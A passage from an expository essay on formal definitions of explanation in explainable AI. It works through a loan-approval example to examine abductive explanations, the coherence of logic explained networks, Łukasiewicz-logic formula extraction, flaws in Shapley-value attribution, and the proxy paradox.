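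This task was similar to what readers of logical explanations must do. A specification is valid if every plan that satisfies it wins, just as entailment requires the conclusion to hold in every case that satisfies the premises. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan. In the loan example, the same mistake would be to read {¬d}, think of Ana, and conclude that having no heavy debt guarantees approval. Model reconciliation assumes that the listener never makes this mistake.

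Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a sequel also titled *STL*, tried to prevent it by having people work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten cases, answering either "valid" or "invalid". In two of the groups, participants had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification before calling it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, the software checked whether each path met the specification.

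| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All the groups beat guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from each other, so the extra time helped little, if at all. These figures exclude eight people who had given up. In the group without feedback, about a third of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. One participant had found a good method, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught and checking whether the rules allowed that, which is how a solver looks for a counterexample.

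These results may not apply to Ana's case. The formulas in the earlier study contained between 17 and 49 symbols, and those in the later one up to 97, whereas {s, ¬d} contains two facts. Most participants were beginners who had a single session, and the subject was robot motion. Other studies found higher scores for easier tasks. In one cited by Siu and colleagues, students on a course about the specification language Z recognised its symbols 89% of the time, but correctly interpreted implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%. The robot-motion experiments show that a formula's exact meaning is no evidence that readers will understand it, and that translating it into English may not be enough, but they don't show that people can't use short logical explanations.

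### Should understanding be part of the definition?

Barbiero and colleagues could reply that truth and intelligibility are separate matters, and that an explanation nobody understands is still an explanation, only an unhelpful one. Ordinary language supports them. "The bank explained its decision, but Ana didn't understand the explanation" is a perfectly sensible complaint, and if understanding were part of the definition it would be a contradiction. (Leue and colleagues can partly avoid this, because their typical applicant may understand what Ana doesn't.)

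Separate definitions also make it easier to catch a bank that misleads people. A short, friendly, false letter may leave Ana feeling that she understands the decision, but judging by the confident experts in the 2023 study, that feeling is weak evidence that she does. A solver can check whether {s, ¬d} guarantees approval without relying on anyone's sense of understanding. Conversely, a list of 452 pixels may provably fix the classifier's output and still mean nothing to the person who receives it.

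The reply doesn't justify leaving the listener out altogether. Whether a set of sentences fills the gap in the loan officer's knowledge depends on what he already knows, but not on whether he has read or understood the sentences. Van Fraassen similarly thought that whether an explanation answers a question depends on the question. The definition can therefore include the listener's knowledge as an input, along with the classifier and the decision, and anyone can then compute what the officer needs to hear. To test whether he understands it, one can give him a few new applications and ask him to predict the decisions.

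## Can Boolean sentences stay true to a continuous classifier?

Until now, every applicant has either had a steady income or not. Neural networks usually compute with numbers, so a bank might instead score each applicant's income from 0 (none) to 1 (completely steady), and their guarantor from 0 (nobody) to 1 (someone who covers the whole loan). For applicants without heavy debt, the approval rule reduces to "steady income or guarantor". One numerical version of this adds the two scores, x and y, and caps the sum at 1:

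f(x, y) = min(1, x + y)

The bank approves the application if the result is at least 0.5.

Eva scores 0.2 for income and 0.2 for her guarantor, a total of 0.4, so the bank refuses her. Finn scores 0.2 and 0.4, a total of 0.6, so the bank approves him. To explain these decisions in Boolean logic, where every sentence is either true or false, someone has to turn each score into a yes or no. The usual way is to apply the threshold of 0.5 to the inputs too, so that x means "the income score is at least 0.5" and y means the same for the guarantor score. Both applicants then get the same description, ¬x ∧ ¬y. The bank would be giving the same reason, that the applicant has neither a steady income nor a guarantor, for refusing Eva and for approving Finn.

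The function and the scores come from *Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to a 2023 definition by some of the same researchers. The 2023 definition allows both explanations, since {¬x, ¬y} is a set of sentences. This mistake can't occur in an abductive explanation, because its facts must guarantee the decision for everyone who shares them.

### Logic explained networks

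The follow-up is mainly about a type of neural network that Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Logic Explained Networks*. The inputs of such a network are scores between 0 and 1 for concepts that people already have words for, such as "high blood pressure". After training, a program extracts a formula for each class:

1. It runs the network on the available data.
2. It replaces every input and output score with 1 or 0, using a threshold such as 0.5.
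3. It lists the results in a truth table.
4. It describes each row that belongs to the class and joins the descriptions with "or".

For example, "exclusive or" (XOR) is true when exactly one of two things is true. The inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) both belong to the class, and their descriptions are ¬x ∧ y and x ∧ ¬y. Joining them gives the correct formula, (¬x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y). To keep formulas short, the program removes inputs that matter little and can leave out rare descriptions.

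These networks can form chains. For a dataset on political regimes, one network turns 483 indicators, such as media bias, into 82 broader ones, such as freedom of expression. A second network uses those to classify whether a country is an electoral democracy. Each network has its own formulas, and substituting the first network's formulas into the second's should explain the whole chain.

Ciravegna and colleagues wrote that explanations extracted from an interpretable-by-design network perfectly match its predictions. The example of Eva and Finn shows how the match can fail. Finn's row in the truth table is (0, 0), so the formula for approval includes his description. The other three rows also contain approvals, so the formula covers all four rows and is true of everybody, including Eva.

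### When rounding is safe

Write δ for rounding at the threshold: δ(t) is 1 if t is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Applied to a list of scores, it rounds each one. Fioravanti and colleagues call a function f *δ-coherent* at an input v if rounding the input first makes no difference to the rounded output:

δ(f(v)) = δ(f(δ(v)))

The function as a whole is δ-coherent if this holds for every input.

| Input | Decision | Rounded input | Decision there | Coherent? |
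|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | refuse | (0, 0) | refuse | yes |
| (0.2, 0.2), Eva | refuse | (0, 0) | refuse | yes |
| (0.2, 0.4), Finn | approve | (0, 0) | refuse | no |
| (0.3, 0.3) | approve | (0, 0) | refuse | no |
| (0.6, 0.1) | approve | (1, 0) | approve | yes |

The bank's function is incoherent wherever both scores are below 0.5 but add up to at least 0.5. These inputs form a triangle that covers an eighth of the unit square.

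Using max(x, y) as the numerical version of "or" avoids this problem, because the larger of two scores is at least 0.5 exactly when x or y is. This makes max coherent, and min(x, y) is likewise coherent as a version of "and". If s, d and g now stand for scores, a bank could compute max(min(s, 1 − d), g). The original approval rule would then describe its decisions correctly, except perhaps for applicants whose debt score is exactly 0.5.

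A Boolean explanation requires that inputs with the same description always get the same decision, which holds exactly when f is coherent. If f is coherent, two inputs with the same description both get the decision of their shared rounded version. Conversely, if inputs with the same description always get the same decision, f must be coherent, because v and its rounded version δ(v) have the same description.

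### Explaining a chain one stage at a time

Suppose the output of f goes into a second function, h. If both are coherent, so is the chain:

δ(h(f(v))) = δ(h(δ(f(v)))), because h is coherent at f(v)

= δ(h(δ(f(δ(v))))), because f is coherent at v

= δ(h(f(δ(v)))), because h is coherent at f(δ(v))

Coherent functions therefore form a category. The *explaining functor* turns each of them into a Boolean function B(f), which takes only zeros and ones as inputs and rounds the output of f. It preserves composition:

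B(h ∘ f) = B(h) ∘ B(f)

where h ∘ f means "first f, then h". For a Boolean input, this is the first line of the proof above. In practice, it means that one can explain each stage separately, substitute one formula into the other, and get a correct explanation of the chain.

If a stage is incoherent, combining the explanations of separate stages can give a badly wrong result. Restated as a loan decision, Fioravanti and colleagues' counterexample has two stages. The first computes an applicant's "financial strength", which is 0.2 if the income score is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The second approves everyone whose strength is above 0. Explaining each stage separately gives two formulas: applicants are strong exactly when they have a steady income, and the bank approves them exactly when they are strong. Together, these formulas imply that the bank approves exactly the applicants with a steady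 income. But the bank approves everyone, because strength is never 0. The first stage is coherent, but the second isn't, because it treats 0.2 like 1 even though 0.2 rounds to 0.

Program analysts call the same equation *completeness*. Abstract interpretation tracks rough descriptions of a program's values, such as "positive", instead of the exact values. *Making Abstract Domains Condensing* calls a set of descriptions complete for a function if replacing the exact input with its description loses nothing in the description of the output. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) notes that one can safely analyse a chain of functions step by step when the outer function is complete at the output of the inner one. The second stage of the loan example fails this condition at 0.2.

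### Two corrections that need correcting

Most networks probably aren't coherent, so Fioravanti and colleagues propose two ways to make a function coherent while leaving it unchanged wherever it is already coherent. Theorem 4 replaces the output f(v) at incoherent inputs with r(v), where r is some coherent function. The construction behind Theorem 3 adds an extra input c and returns c at those inputs.

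Neither construction works as stated. Let r always be 1, and take the input (0.3, 0.3). The bank's function is incoherent there, so the corrected output is 1. But the function is coherent at (0, 0), so the corrected output there is still 0. Since (0.3, 0.3) rounds to (0, 0), rounding still changes the decision. This correction doesn't change any decisions, because the bank already approved everyone in the triangle. The extra input fails in the same way. If c is 1, the output at (0.3, 0.3, 1) is 1, but the output at the rounded input (0, 0, 1) is 0.

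The mistake seems to come from a remark just after the definition, that a function coherent at one input is also coherent at every input that rounds to the same point. The table contradicts this, because the bank's function is coherent at (0.1, 0.1) but not at (0.3, 0.3). The proofs assume that if v is incoherent, the correction also applies at δ(v). It never does, because rounding δ(v) a second time changes nothing, so δ(v) is always coherent.

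Both constructions work if we use an input's description to decide whether to apply the correction. Call a description safe if the function is coherent at every input that has it, and correct the function at all inputs with unsafe descriptions. Then v and δ(v) are always treated the same way. The function is unchanged at inputs with safe descriptions. At the other inputs, the output is either r(v), where r is coherent, or c, and rounding c twice gives the same result as rounding it once.

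The repair has a price. The description ¬x ∧ ¬y is unsafe, so if r is always 1, the corrected classifier approves Eva, along with people who have no income and no guarantor at all. If we insist on leaving every coherent input alone, there is no choice about the corrected decisions. Rounded inputs are coherent and so keep their decisions, and every other input has to match its rounded version. The bank's classifier then turns into x ∨ y, which refuses Finn. (This rescues the bare statement of Theorem 3, which only claims that a suitable function with an extra input exists, but the extra input then does nothing.)

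Either way, the explanation becomes consistent, but it explains a corrected classifier that disagrees with the original on an eighth of all possible inputs. No correction that keeps the same two letters can lower that fraction, because it has to give one decision to every input described by ¬x ∧ ¬y, and the original approves half of those inputs and refuses the other half.

Fioravanti and colleagues also report that setting r to 1 made explanations more accurate in earlier work. They cite *PyTorch, Explain! A Python library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software library and contains no such comparison.

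### Why no correction respects composition

No correction respects composition (Theorem 5), where a correction is any rule that assigns a coherent function to each function and leaves coherent ones unchanged. The published proof relies on two incoherent inputs with the same description but opposite decisions. Such inputs can't exist when there are only two classes, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

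The second stage of the loan example refuses at strength 0 and approves at 0.2. Both values have the same description, so a correction has to change the decision at one of them. If the first stage gives every applicant a strength of 0.2, the chain approves everyone. The chain is then a constant function, which is coherent, so correcting it as a whole changes nothing. But if we correct the stages separately, and the correction changes the decision at 0.2, the second stage refuses at 0.2 and the chain refuses everyone. If the correction changes the decision at 0 instead, a first stage that always outputs 0 causes the same problem. A correction that adds an input has a more basic problem, because the first stage's output no longer matches the second stage's inputs.

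The last three theorems recover a functor by redefining composition. Two functions are equivalent if the correction turns them into the same function, and composing them means correcting both and then chaining the results. Explanations do compose under this definition, but they explain a chain of corrected functions, while the bank's network still runs the uncorrected ones. According to the abstract, the functor also preserves logical entailment, but the eight theorems are about composition and none mentions entailment.

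*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) takes a different, categorical approach. It describes a system's wiring with a diagram and assigns meanings to its parts separately, so that one can reason about the wiring and the meanings independently.

### Two experiments on synthetic data

Fioravanti and colleagues trained logic explained networks on two functions, XOR and the capped sum, which they call fuzzy OR. For each function, they used 1,000 training points and 250 validation points spread evenly over the unit square. They concentrated the 1,000 test points in difficult regions, near the central decision boundary for XOR and around the triangle for fuzzy OR.

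| Function | Class | Extracted rule | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | (x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y) | 94.8% |
| XOR | 1 | (x ∧ ¬y) ∨ (y ∧ ¬x) | 94.8% |
| Fuzzy OR | 0 | ¬y | 67.1% |
| Fuzzy OR | 1 | x ∨ ¬x | 75.7% |
| Fuzzy OR with nc | 0 | ¬x ∧ ¬nc | 83.8% |
| Fuzzy OR with nc | 1 | x ∨ nc | 83.8% |

Their version of XOR rounds its inputs first, so it is coherent by construction, and the extracted rules are correct. The missing 5.2% probably come from points near the threshold, because the network had to compute x and y itself in this experiment and could put such points on the wrong side.

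For fuzzy OR, the rule for class 1 is "x or not x", which is true of every input and therefore uninformative. Its accuracy of 75.7% is the share of test points in class 1. No rule using only x and y could have done better, because such a rule must give the same answer for every input where ¬x ∧ ¬y holds. In that group, class 1 is the better answer, since it is correct for the incoherent points, about 33% of the test set, while only 24% of the test set was in class 0. The rule that most people would expect, x ∨ y, is right exactly at the coherent points, so it would have scored only 67.1%.

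The 98.5% coherence reported for the training points is harder to understand. If the points really are spread evenly, about an eighth of them should fall in the triangle, so coherence should be about 87.5%.

The last two rows of the table add a letter, nc, which is true of the incoherent points. This raises the accuracy to 83.8% for both classes. For fuzzy OR itself, the rule x ∨ y ∨ nc would be right everywhere, but the extracted rule omits y. *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues), a preprint from March 2025, labels the same figures "fidelity", which normally means agreement with the network rather than with the correct answers. The network got only 88.4% of these test points right, so the two measures could differ considerably.

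### "We approved you because you are not coherent"

With the new letter, Finn's explanation is nc, which means the bank approved him because its decision about him differs from the one it would make about someone with his scores rounded. That reason doesn't describe Finn's finances. To check whether nc is true of him, the bank must run the classifier on both his real and rounded scores and compare the results, so it needs to know the decision before it can give the reason.

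The same trick works for every yes-or-no classifier, however complicated, because reversing the decision for the rounded scores whenever nc is true always gives the right answer. High accuracy with nc is therefore weak evidence that a rule has captured how the classifier works. In the experiment, the improvement from 75.7% to 83.8% mainly shows that nc carries information about the answer.

The letter is more useful as a warning, because it identifies the applicants for whom a Boolean explanation would be misleading. The bank could give those people a different kind of explanation. An auditor can also use the share of incoherent applicants to judge how well the vocabulary suits the classifier. Measuring that share takes only two runs of the classifier per applicant.

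A more informative remedy would be a finer vocabulary. *Making Abstract Domains Condensing* describes a systematic way to add the fewest distinctions needed to make the completeness equation hold. The bank could start with a second threshold at 0.25 and a phrase such as "some income" for scores between 0.25 and 0.5. The best rule would then be wrong for a sixteenth of all possible inputs instead of an eighth. Halving the intervals again would halve the error again. But no finite number of thresholds on the separate scores would remove the error, because the boundary between approval and refusal runs diagonally across the square.

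These experiments don't show how common incoherence is in practice, because both functions are artificial and have only two inputs. The preprint lists images as future work, and the conference version lists networks that first predict concepts and then reason from them. Suitable datasets exist, since Ciravegna and colleagues had already applied their networks to intensive-care records, handwritten digits, bird photographs and the data on political regimes. Incoherence may be rare where nearly all the concept scores are close to 0 or 1, and common where many lie in between.

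### Sentences with degrees of truth

Another option is to give up Boolean logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, a sentence can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and the capped sum is one of the basic connectives:

- x ⊕ y ("or") has the value min(1, x + y)
- x ⊙ y ("and") has the value max(0, x + y − 1)
- ¬x has the value 1 − x

The sentence x ⊕ y therefore describes the bank's function exactly. Its value is 0.4 for Eva and 0.6 for Finn. The language can also express the threshold, because x ⊕ y ⊕ x ⊕ y has the value 1 exactly when the scores add up to at least 0.5. If a sentence counts as true when its value is 1, this one is true of Finn but not of Eva, because for Eva its value is only 0.8.

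This works for whole networks. In *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2024) prove that networks with whole-number weights, units that replace negative results with zero, and inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 compute exactly the functions that Łukasiewicz formulas express. Their algorithm finds a formula for each unit and substitutes the formulas into one another, layer by layer. It rounds nothing, so combining the formulas introduces no errors. For example, a network that computes min(1, max(0, s − d) + g) has the formula (s ⊙ ¬d) ⊕ g, the same shape as the original loan rule.

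Two networks that compute the same function can produce different formulas. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows that the logic's axioms are enough to turn one formula into the other, so the two explanations agree in a precise sense.

So Eva's and Finn's explanations contradict each other because they use Boolean sentences with two coarse letters, not because they use sentences. The 2023 definition allows any logic, and Fioravanti and colleagues note that their theory extends beyond the Boolean case.

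The exact formulas can be extremely long, though. Zhang and Bölcskei give a bound of 2ᵐ − 1 letters for a single unit, where m is the sum of the sizes of its input weights. Fractional weights also require either an extension of the logic or a way to avoid extending it. Preto and Finger (2026) avoid both problems in *A polynomial-size logical twin for neural networks* by adding auxiliary letters and a set of sentences that fixes their values. To express a third of x, for instance, they add a letter z and require z ⊕ z ⊕ z to have the same value as x. They also require z to be at most 1/3, because any larger z would also work when x is 1.

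The result is a formula plus a set of sentences that together determine the network's output for every input. Their total size grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and for networks with 500 units the program took less than five seconds on average. Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to read such formulas, especially large ones, and see verification as the more immediate use.

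For a small classifier, ordinary arithmetic may be the better language. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) uses sentences that can contain sums and inequalities. In such a language, the bank's whole rule is x + y ≥ 0.5. Finn could then learn that his scores add up to at least 0.5, and Eva could learn that hers are 0.1 short.

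## What have formal definitions contributed to explainable AI?

The coherence test shows that the bank's Boolean explanation of Finn's approval is wrong. The 2023 definition by Barbiero and colleagues cannot show this, because it specifies only what kind of thing an explanation is.

Defining what kind of thing an explanation is can still be useful, even though an explanation that fits the definition may be nonsense. Barbiero and colleagues expect fewer ill-posed questions, tidier taxonomies and a clearer view of what nobody has studied yet. Their comparison of heat maps and bar charts is a fair example of the first benefit, because writing both as sentences separates an explanation's content from its appearance. They also found a shortage of work on turning heat maps into sentences. Their taxonomy is the easiest part to test because they wrote it in formulas.

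### A taxonomy in formulas

Surveys of XAI usually separate *post-hoc* explainers, which explain a classifier after training, from *intrinsic* ones, which learn to predict and explain together. They also separate *model-specific* explainers, which depend on the internal design of the classifier (the "model"), from *model-agnostic* ones, which don't. Barbiero and colleagues define each type by what it takes as input.

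| Type | What it takes from the trained classifier | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc | outputs, inputs, parameters | saliency maps, LIME, SHAP |
| Model-specific | outputs, inputs, parameters | saliency maps, all intrinsic explainers |
| Model-agnostic | outputs, inputs | LIME, SHAP |
| Intrinsic | nothing, as it has its own data and parameters | decision trees, linear methods |

Post-hoc and model-specific explainers have the same formula, so every post-hoc explainer is model-specific. Yet LIME and SHAP are listed as both post-hoc and model-agnostic, which the formulas don't allow. The formulas also conflict with the list of examples, which counts intrinsic explainers as model-specific even though, by their own formula, they take nothing from another classifier.

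The framework already has an arrow that discards an input, which is enough to repair the first conflict. All post-hoc explainers could take outputs, inputs and parameters. Those that discard the parameters straight away would be model-agnostic, and the rest would be model-specific.

This is still not quite right for LIME, which needs the classifier's outputs for inputs that nobody submitted. A better test uses two neural networks with different parameters that make the same eight loan decisions. An explainer is model-agnostic if it always gives Ana the same explanation for both. By this test abductive explanations are model-agnostic, because their definition refers only to decisions, although the solver that finds them needs the network's parameters. So "model-agnostic" can describe what an explanation depends on, which matters to an auditor comparing two networks, or what a program needs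 access to, which matters to a bank that wants to keep its parameters secret.

The conflict is hard to see in an informal survey but becomes obvious once someone writes down formally what each type takes as input. Formal statements also made it possible to detect the flaw in the 2025 theorems about coherent functions.

### Was it the first formal definition?

After Hempel and Oppenheim's work from 1948, the 2023 definition could be the first only within XAI, and even there it had predecessors. Abductive explanations had an exact definition by 2018. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, also defined an explanation function, which takes an input and the classifier's output and returns an element of some set G:

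g : X × Y → G

This is close to the 2023 arrow η, except that η also produces the prediction. G can contain anything, so up to this point Wolf and his co-authors have also defined only a type of object.

They then call an explanation function *valid* if one can recover the classifier's output from the explanation with a small average error. They call it *complete* if no information in the input that is nearly independent of the explanation predicts the output well. They prove that, for classifiers with two classes, a valid function is also complete if the error is small enough and neither class is too rare. This is because the explanation and the leftover information couldn't be independent if both revealed the decision.

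However, validity is a weak condition. A function that returns the decision itself is valid, even though it explains an approval only by restating it. A function that returns Ana's whole application form is valid too. Wolf and colleagues also hope that people can understand the elements of G, but they say this part can't be formalised.

The 2023 definition does seem new in leaving the choice of logic open and in using category theory, but that is a much narrower claim than being the first formal definition.

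### Features that have nothing to do with the target

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Stefan Haufe and colleagues, April 2026 version) argues for defining what makes an explanation correct. It criticizes XAI researchers for usually inventing an algorithm first and then treating whatever it returns as the explanation. LIME's inventors, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so nobody can tell when it highlights the wrong ones.

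Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum standard, the *statistical association property*. If a method gives feature xⱼ an importance eⱼ that differs significantly from zero, the feature must be statistically associated with the target y:

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⟹ xⱼ and y are not independent

The target is what the classifier is meant to predict, such as an applicant's ability to repay, not the classifier's own output.

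One of their two examples is easy to restate for a bank. Clerks rate each applicant's ability to repay, and every clerk marks all applicants down by a fixed amount, the clerk's strictness. Applicants meet clerks at random, so strictness has nothing to do with ability. If Y is ability, X₂ strictness and X₁ the rating, then

X₁ = Y − X₂

and the best predictor of Y is X₁ + X₂. An applicant with an ability of 7 who meets a clerk with a strictness of 2 gets a rating of 5, and the classifier adds the 2 back. Both features have weight 1. A method that reports the weights therefore makes the clerk's strictness look as important as the rating.

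Features like X₂ are called *suppressor variables*. They carry no information about the target but help a model correct another feature that does. In a medical example from the same paper, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good classifier uses age to correct the reading.

In the other example, the correction is imperfect. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X₁ is Y plus random noise, and X₂ is pure noise that is correlated with the noise in X₁. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the two noises have variances of 0.8 and 0.5. The best linear classifier then has weights of about 0.85 for X₁ and −0.53 for X₂. Subtracting part of X₂ reduces the noise variance in X₁ from 0.8 to 0.6, which raises accuracy from about 87% to 90%. Although X₂ improves the classifier, it is a mistake to conclude from its weight that X₂ predicts Y.

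Haufe and colleagues bring together proofs that many popular methods give importance to suppressors:

- gradients, integrated gradients, and two methods that pass relevance back through a network's layers (LRP and DTD)
- LIME, Shapley values and both main versions of SHAP
- permutation importance and partial dependence plots
- counterfactual explanations

Researchers often check such methods by removing a highlighted feature and seeing whether the classifier gets worse. This check doesn't reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor does make the classifier worse, so a method that highlights suppressors looks faithful.

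If a hiring system puts weight on gender, a regulator can't tell from the weight alone whether the system is using gender to predict performance or removing the effect of gender from another feature.

However, the statistical association property can rule out the right answer when features matter only in combination. Suppose the target is the exclusive or (XOR) of two independent coin flips. Together the flips determine the target, but neither alone is associated with it, so a method with the property has to give both an importance of zero. XOR is the purest case of an interaction, and Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary for purposes that include discovering complex interactions between genes. A version of the property for sets of features would avoid the problem.

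They propose that researchers work in six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other affected people need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and well-defined problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse in theory whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

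Defining a problem before developing methods can also show that it has no general solution. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues formalised the problem of finding the smallest real-world change that would reverse a decision. They found that solving it generally requires complete knowledge of how the features causally affect one another, which observational data can't provide. They then developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

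### When the deciding feature scores zero

Logical definitions also exposed a different problem, which concerns the classifier itself. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a total among the players, in this case the features. The value of a set S of features is the classifier's average output over all inputs that agree with the applicant on S. A feature's score is the average change in this value when the feature joins the set, over all orders in which the features could join.

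If approval counts as 1, refusal counts as 0, and all eight inputs are equally likely, the average output is 5/8. Ana's output is 1, and her scores add up to the difference, 3/8. Her income and her lack of debt get about 0.29 each, and her lack of a guarantor gets about −0.21.

Her only abductive explanation is {s, ¬d}. Her lack of a guarantor appears in no abductive explanation, so it is *irrelevant* by the logical definition. Its score isn't zero, but this is hardly an error, because most people without a guarantor don't get the loan. Lacking one lowered her chances until the other two facts made up for it.

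Other cases are harder to defend. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss one that works for a bank that gives applicants a number:

| Steady income | Guarantor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
| no | no | −0.5 |

Suppose an applicant has both a steady income and a guarantor. The steady income guarantees a result of 1, with or without the guarantor. The average result is 0.75. Adding income first raises this value to 1, a change of 0.25. Adding the guarantor first raises it to 1.25, and adding income then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Income's two changes average to 0, so it scores 0. The guarantor scores 0.25, the average of its change of 0.5 when added first and 0 when added second.

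The feature that settles the result thus appears to have contributed nothing. These are exact values, so a better approximation wouldn't help.

Huang and Marques-Silva had reported such cases since early 2023. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples of irrelevant features with non-zero scores, relevant features with a score of zero, and pairs in which the irrelevant feature scores higher. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses a decision tree with four features. Changing any one of three features reverses the decision, but the fourth, which is irrelevant, has the largest absolute score.

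A defender of SHAP could reply that the critics are judging it by their own definition, since Shapley scores measure how each feature moves an average and no one claimed that they identify which features guarantee an output. This reply works for Ana but less well for the applicant with a steady income, because most people would read a score of zero as "this didn't matter".

The critics' objection is now narrower. Létoffé and colleagues blame the values that SHAP assigns to sets of features, not Shapley's method of dividing a total. They describe corrected scores based on abductive explanations. In the simplest scheme, a set of features has the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. Ana's income and lack of debt then score 1/2 each, and her lack of a guarantor scores 0. Ben's guarantor scores 2/3, and his income and lack of debt score 1/6 each. In the table above, income scores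 1 and the guarantor scores 0.

Such scores can be slow to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even for very simple kinds of classifier, deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard. A score that reliably showed which features are irrelevant would answer that question, so there is probably no fast way to compute it.

### How often were popular methods wrong?

An exact definition also lets researchers count how often explanation methods are wrong. In 2022, Yu and colleagues tested the default settings of LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which returns if-then rules. They used a solver to check whether the features each method identified as supporting a decision guaranteed that decision. The table gives the average percentage of correct explanations, first without and then with the background rules the researchers had learned from the data.

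| Method | Decision lists | Tree ensembles | Neural networks | Decision lists, with rules | Tree ensembles, with rules | Neural networks, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% | 38% | 8% | 31% | 61% | 48% |
| SHAP | 49% | 73% | 59% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Anchor | 24% | 14% | 7% | 74% | 73% | 70% |

SHAP does best, but the test favours long explanations, since a method that listed every feature would score 100%. Most of the correct explanations from all three methods contained many unnecessary features.

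The figures also depend heavily on which inputs one counts as possible. For decision lists, SHAP's explanations went from wrong about half the time to right more than nine times in ten, although the explanations themselves hadn't changed. The higher figures are probably closer to what users would experience, as long as the learned rules hold.

These numbers come from the default tools of 2022 on fairly small classifiers, so quoting them as current error rates would be a mistake. By 2026, researchers had moved from debating how often SHAP fails to debating what should replace its scoring.

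### Explainability as a property of the whole system

The definitions above apply to one explanation at a time. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) instead defines when a whole system is explainable to the people who deal with it.

In their example, an applicant applies for a job with a gender and a field (accounting, sales or IT), and a recruiter has a preferred gender and field. The applicant gets an offer if both match. In one version of the system, applicants see the recruiter's preferences afterwards, and in the other they never do. The two versions make the same offers, but only the first meets this requirement:

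whenever there is no offer, for some attributes α and β, the applicant knows that "with α and β, I might have had an offer"

A weaker requirement is that the applicant knows some attributes might have worked, without knowing which. Xu and colleagues drew the same distinction between knowing a particular explanation and knowing only that one exists. A third version allows attributes that the applicant doesn't control, such as the recruiter's preferences.

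Checking these requirements takes more than one run of the system, because what an applicant knows depends on all the other runs that would have looked the same to them. Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of runs a *hyperproperty*. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a program can check these requirements for any system with finitely many states, though the check may be slow.

This suggests requiring the bank to ensure that every refused applicant can work out what would have led to approval. A regulator could write down this requirement and test whether the bank meets it. Publishing the approval rule would be enough, since Cara could then see that she needed less debt or a guarantor.

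The requirement does not cover fairness, so it is fully met when a woman learns that the recruiter wanted a man. Finkbeiner and Siber note that an applicant may want to treat gender as fixed, and their logic lets each person have their own view of which changes are worth considering.

### Can a precise definition be the wrong one?

A proof that a method meets a definition doesn't show that the definition matches what people wanted. Haufe and colleagues concede this and recommend that people from different disciplines and professions agree on the requirements. That seems sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than proof. Their property has trouble with XOR, which shows how easily a reasonable-looking condition can miss a case.

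People also want explanations for different purposes, which can require conflicting definitions. In the example of the strict clerks, suppose the bank approves an applicant if rating plus strictness is at least 6, and an applicant with a rating of 5 met a clerk with a strictness of 2. The rating doesn't guarantee approval by itself, so the abductive explanation has to include the strictness, but the statistical association property requires strictness to have an importance of zero. An applicant checking the bank's calculation needs to know the clerk's strictness, while a researcher studying who repays loans doesn't. Finkbeiner and Siber say that explainability has no universally correct definition, so they offer a language for writing several.

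Precision can also draw attention away from a badly chosen question. A solver can prove that Cara would get the loan if she found a guarantor, but the proof doesn't answer her question if she wants to know how to manage money better. Haufe and colleagues make a similar complaint about medicine, where treating a symptom may change a classifier's prediction without affecting the disease.

### The proxy paradox

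Some critics would rather give up on explaining complex systems to users after the fact. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper from February that Haufe also co-wrote, argue that this kind of XAI contradicts itself. It explains an opaque classifier through a *proxy*, a second and usually simpler system. They consider two cases:

- The proxy matches the classifier completely and faithfully. Then the classifier is no longer opaque, and the proxy is unnecessary.
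- The proxy doesn't match it completely and faithfully. Then the relation between the two is opaque, and someone needs a third system to explain it. The third system faces the same choice, so the series either ends in an unnecessary system or never ends.

They compare this to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself if and only if it doesn't.

The argument doesn't hold in either case. Suppose the bank's classifier is a neural network, and someone extracts the approval rule and proves it gives the same eight decisions. The network's parameters are as unreadable as before, so Ana still needs the rule. If having the rule means the network no longer counts as opaque, the explanation has succeeded, and there is no contradiction.

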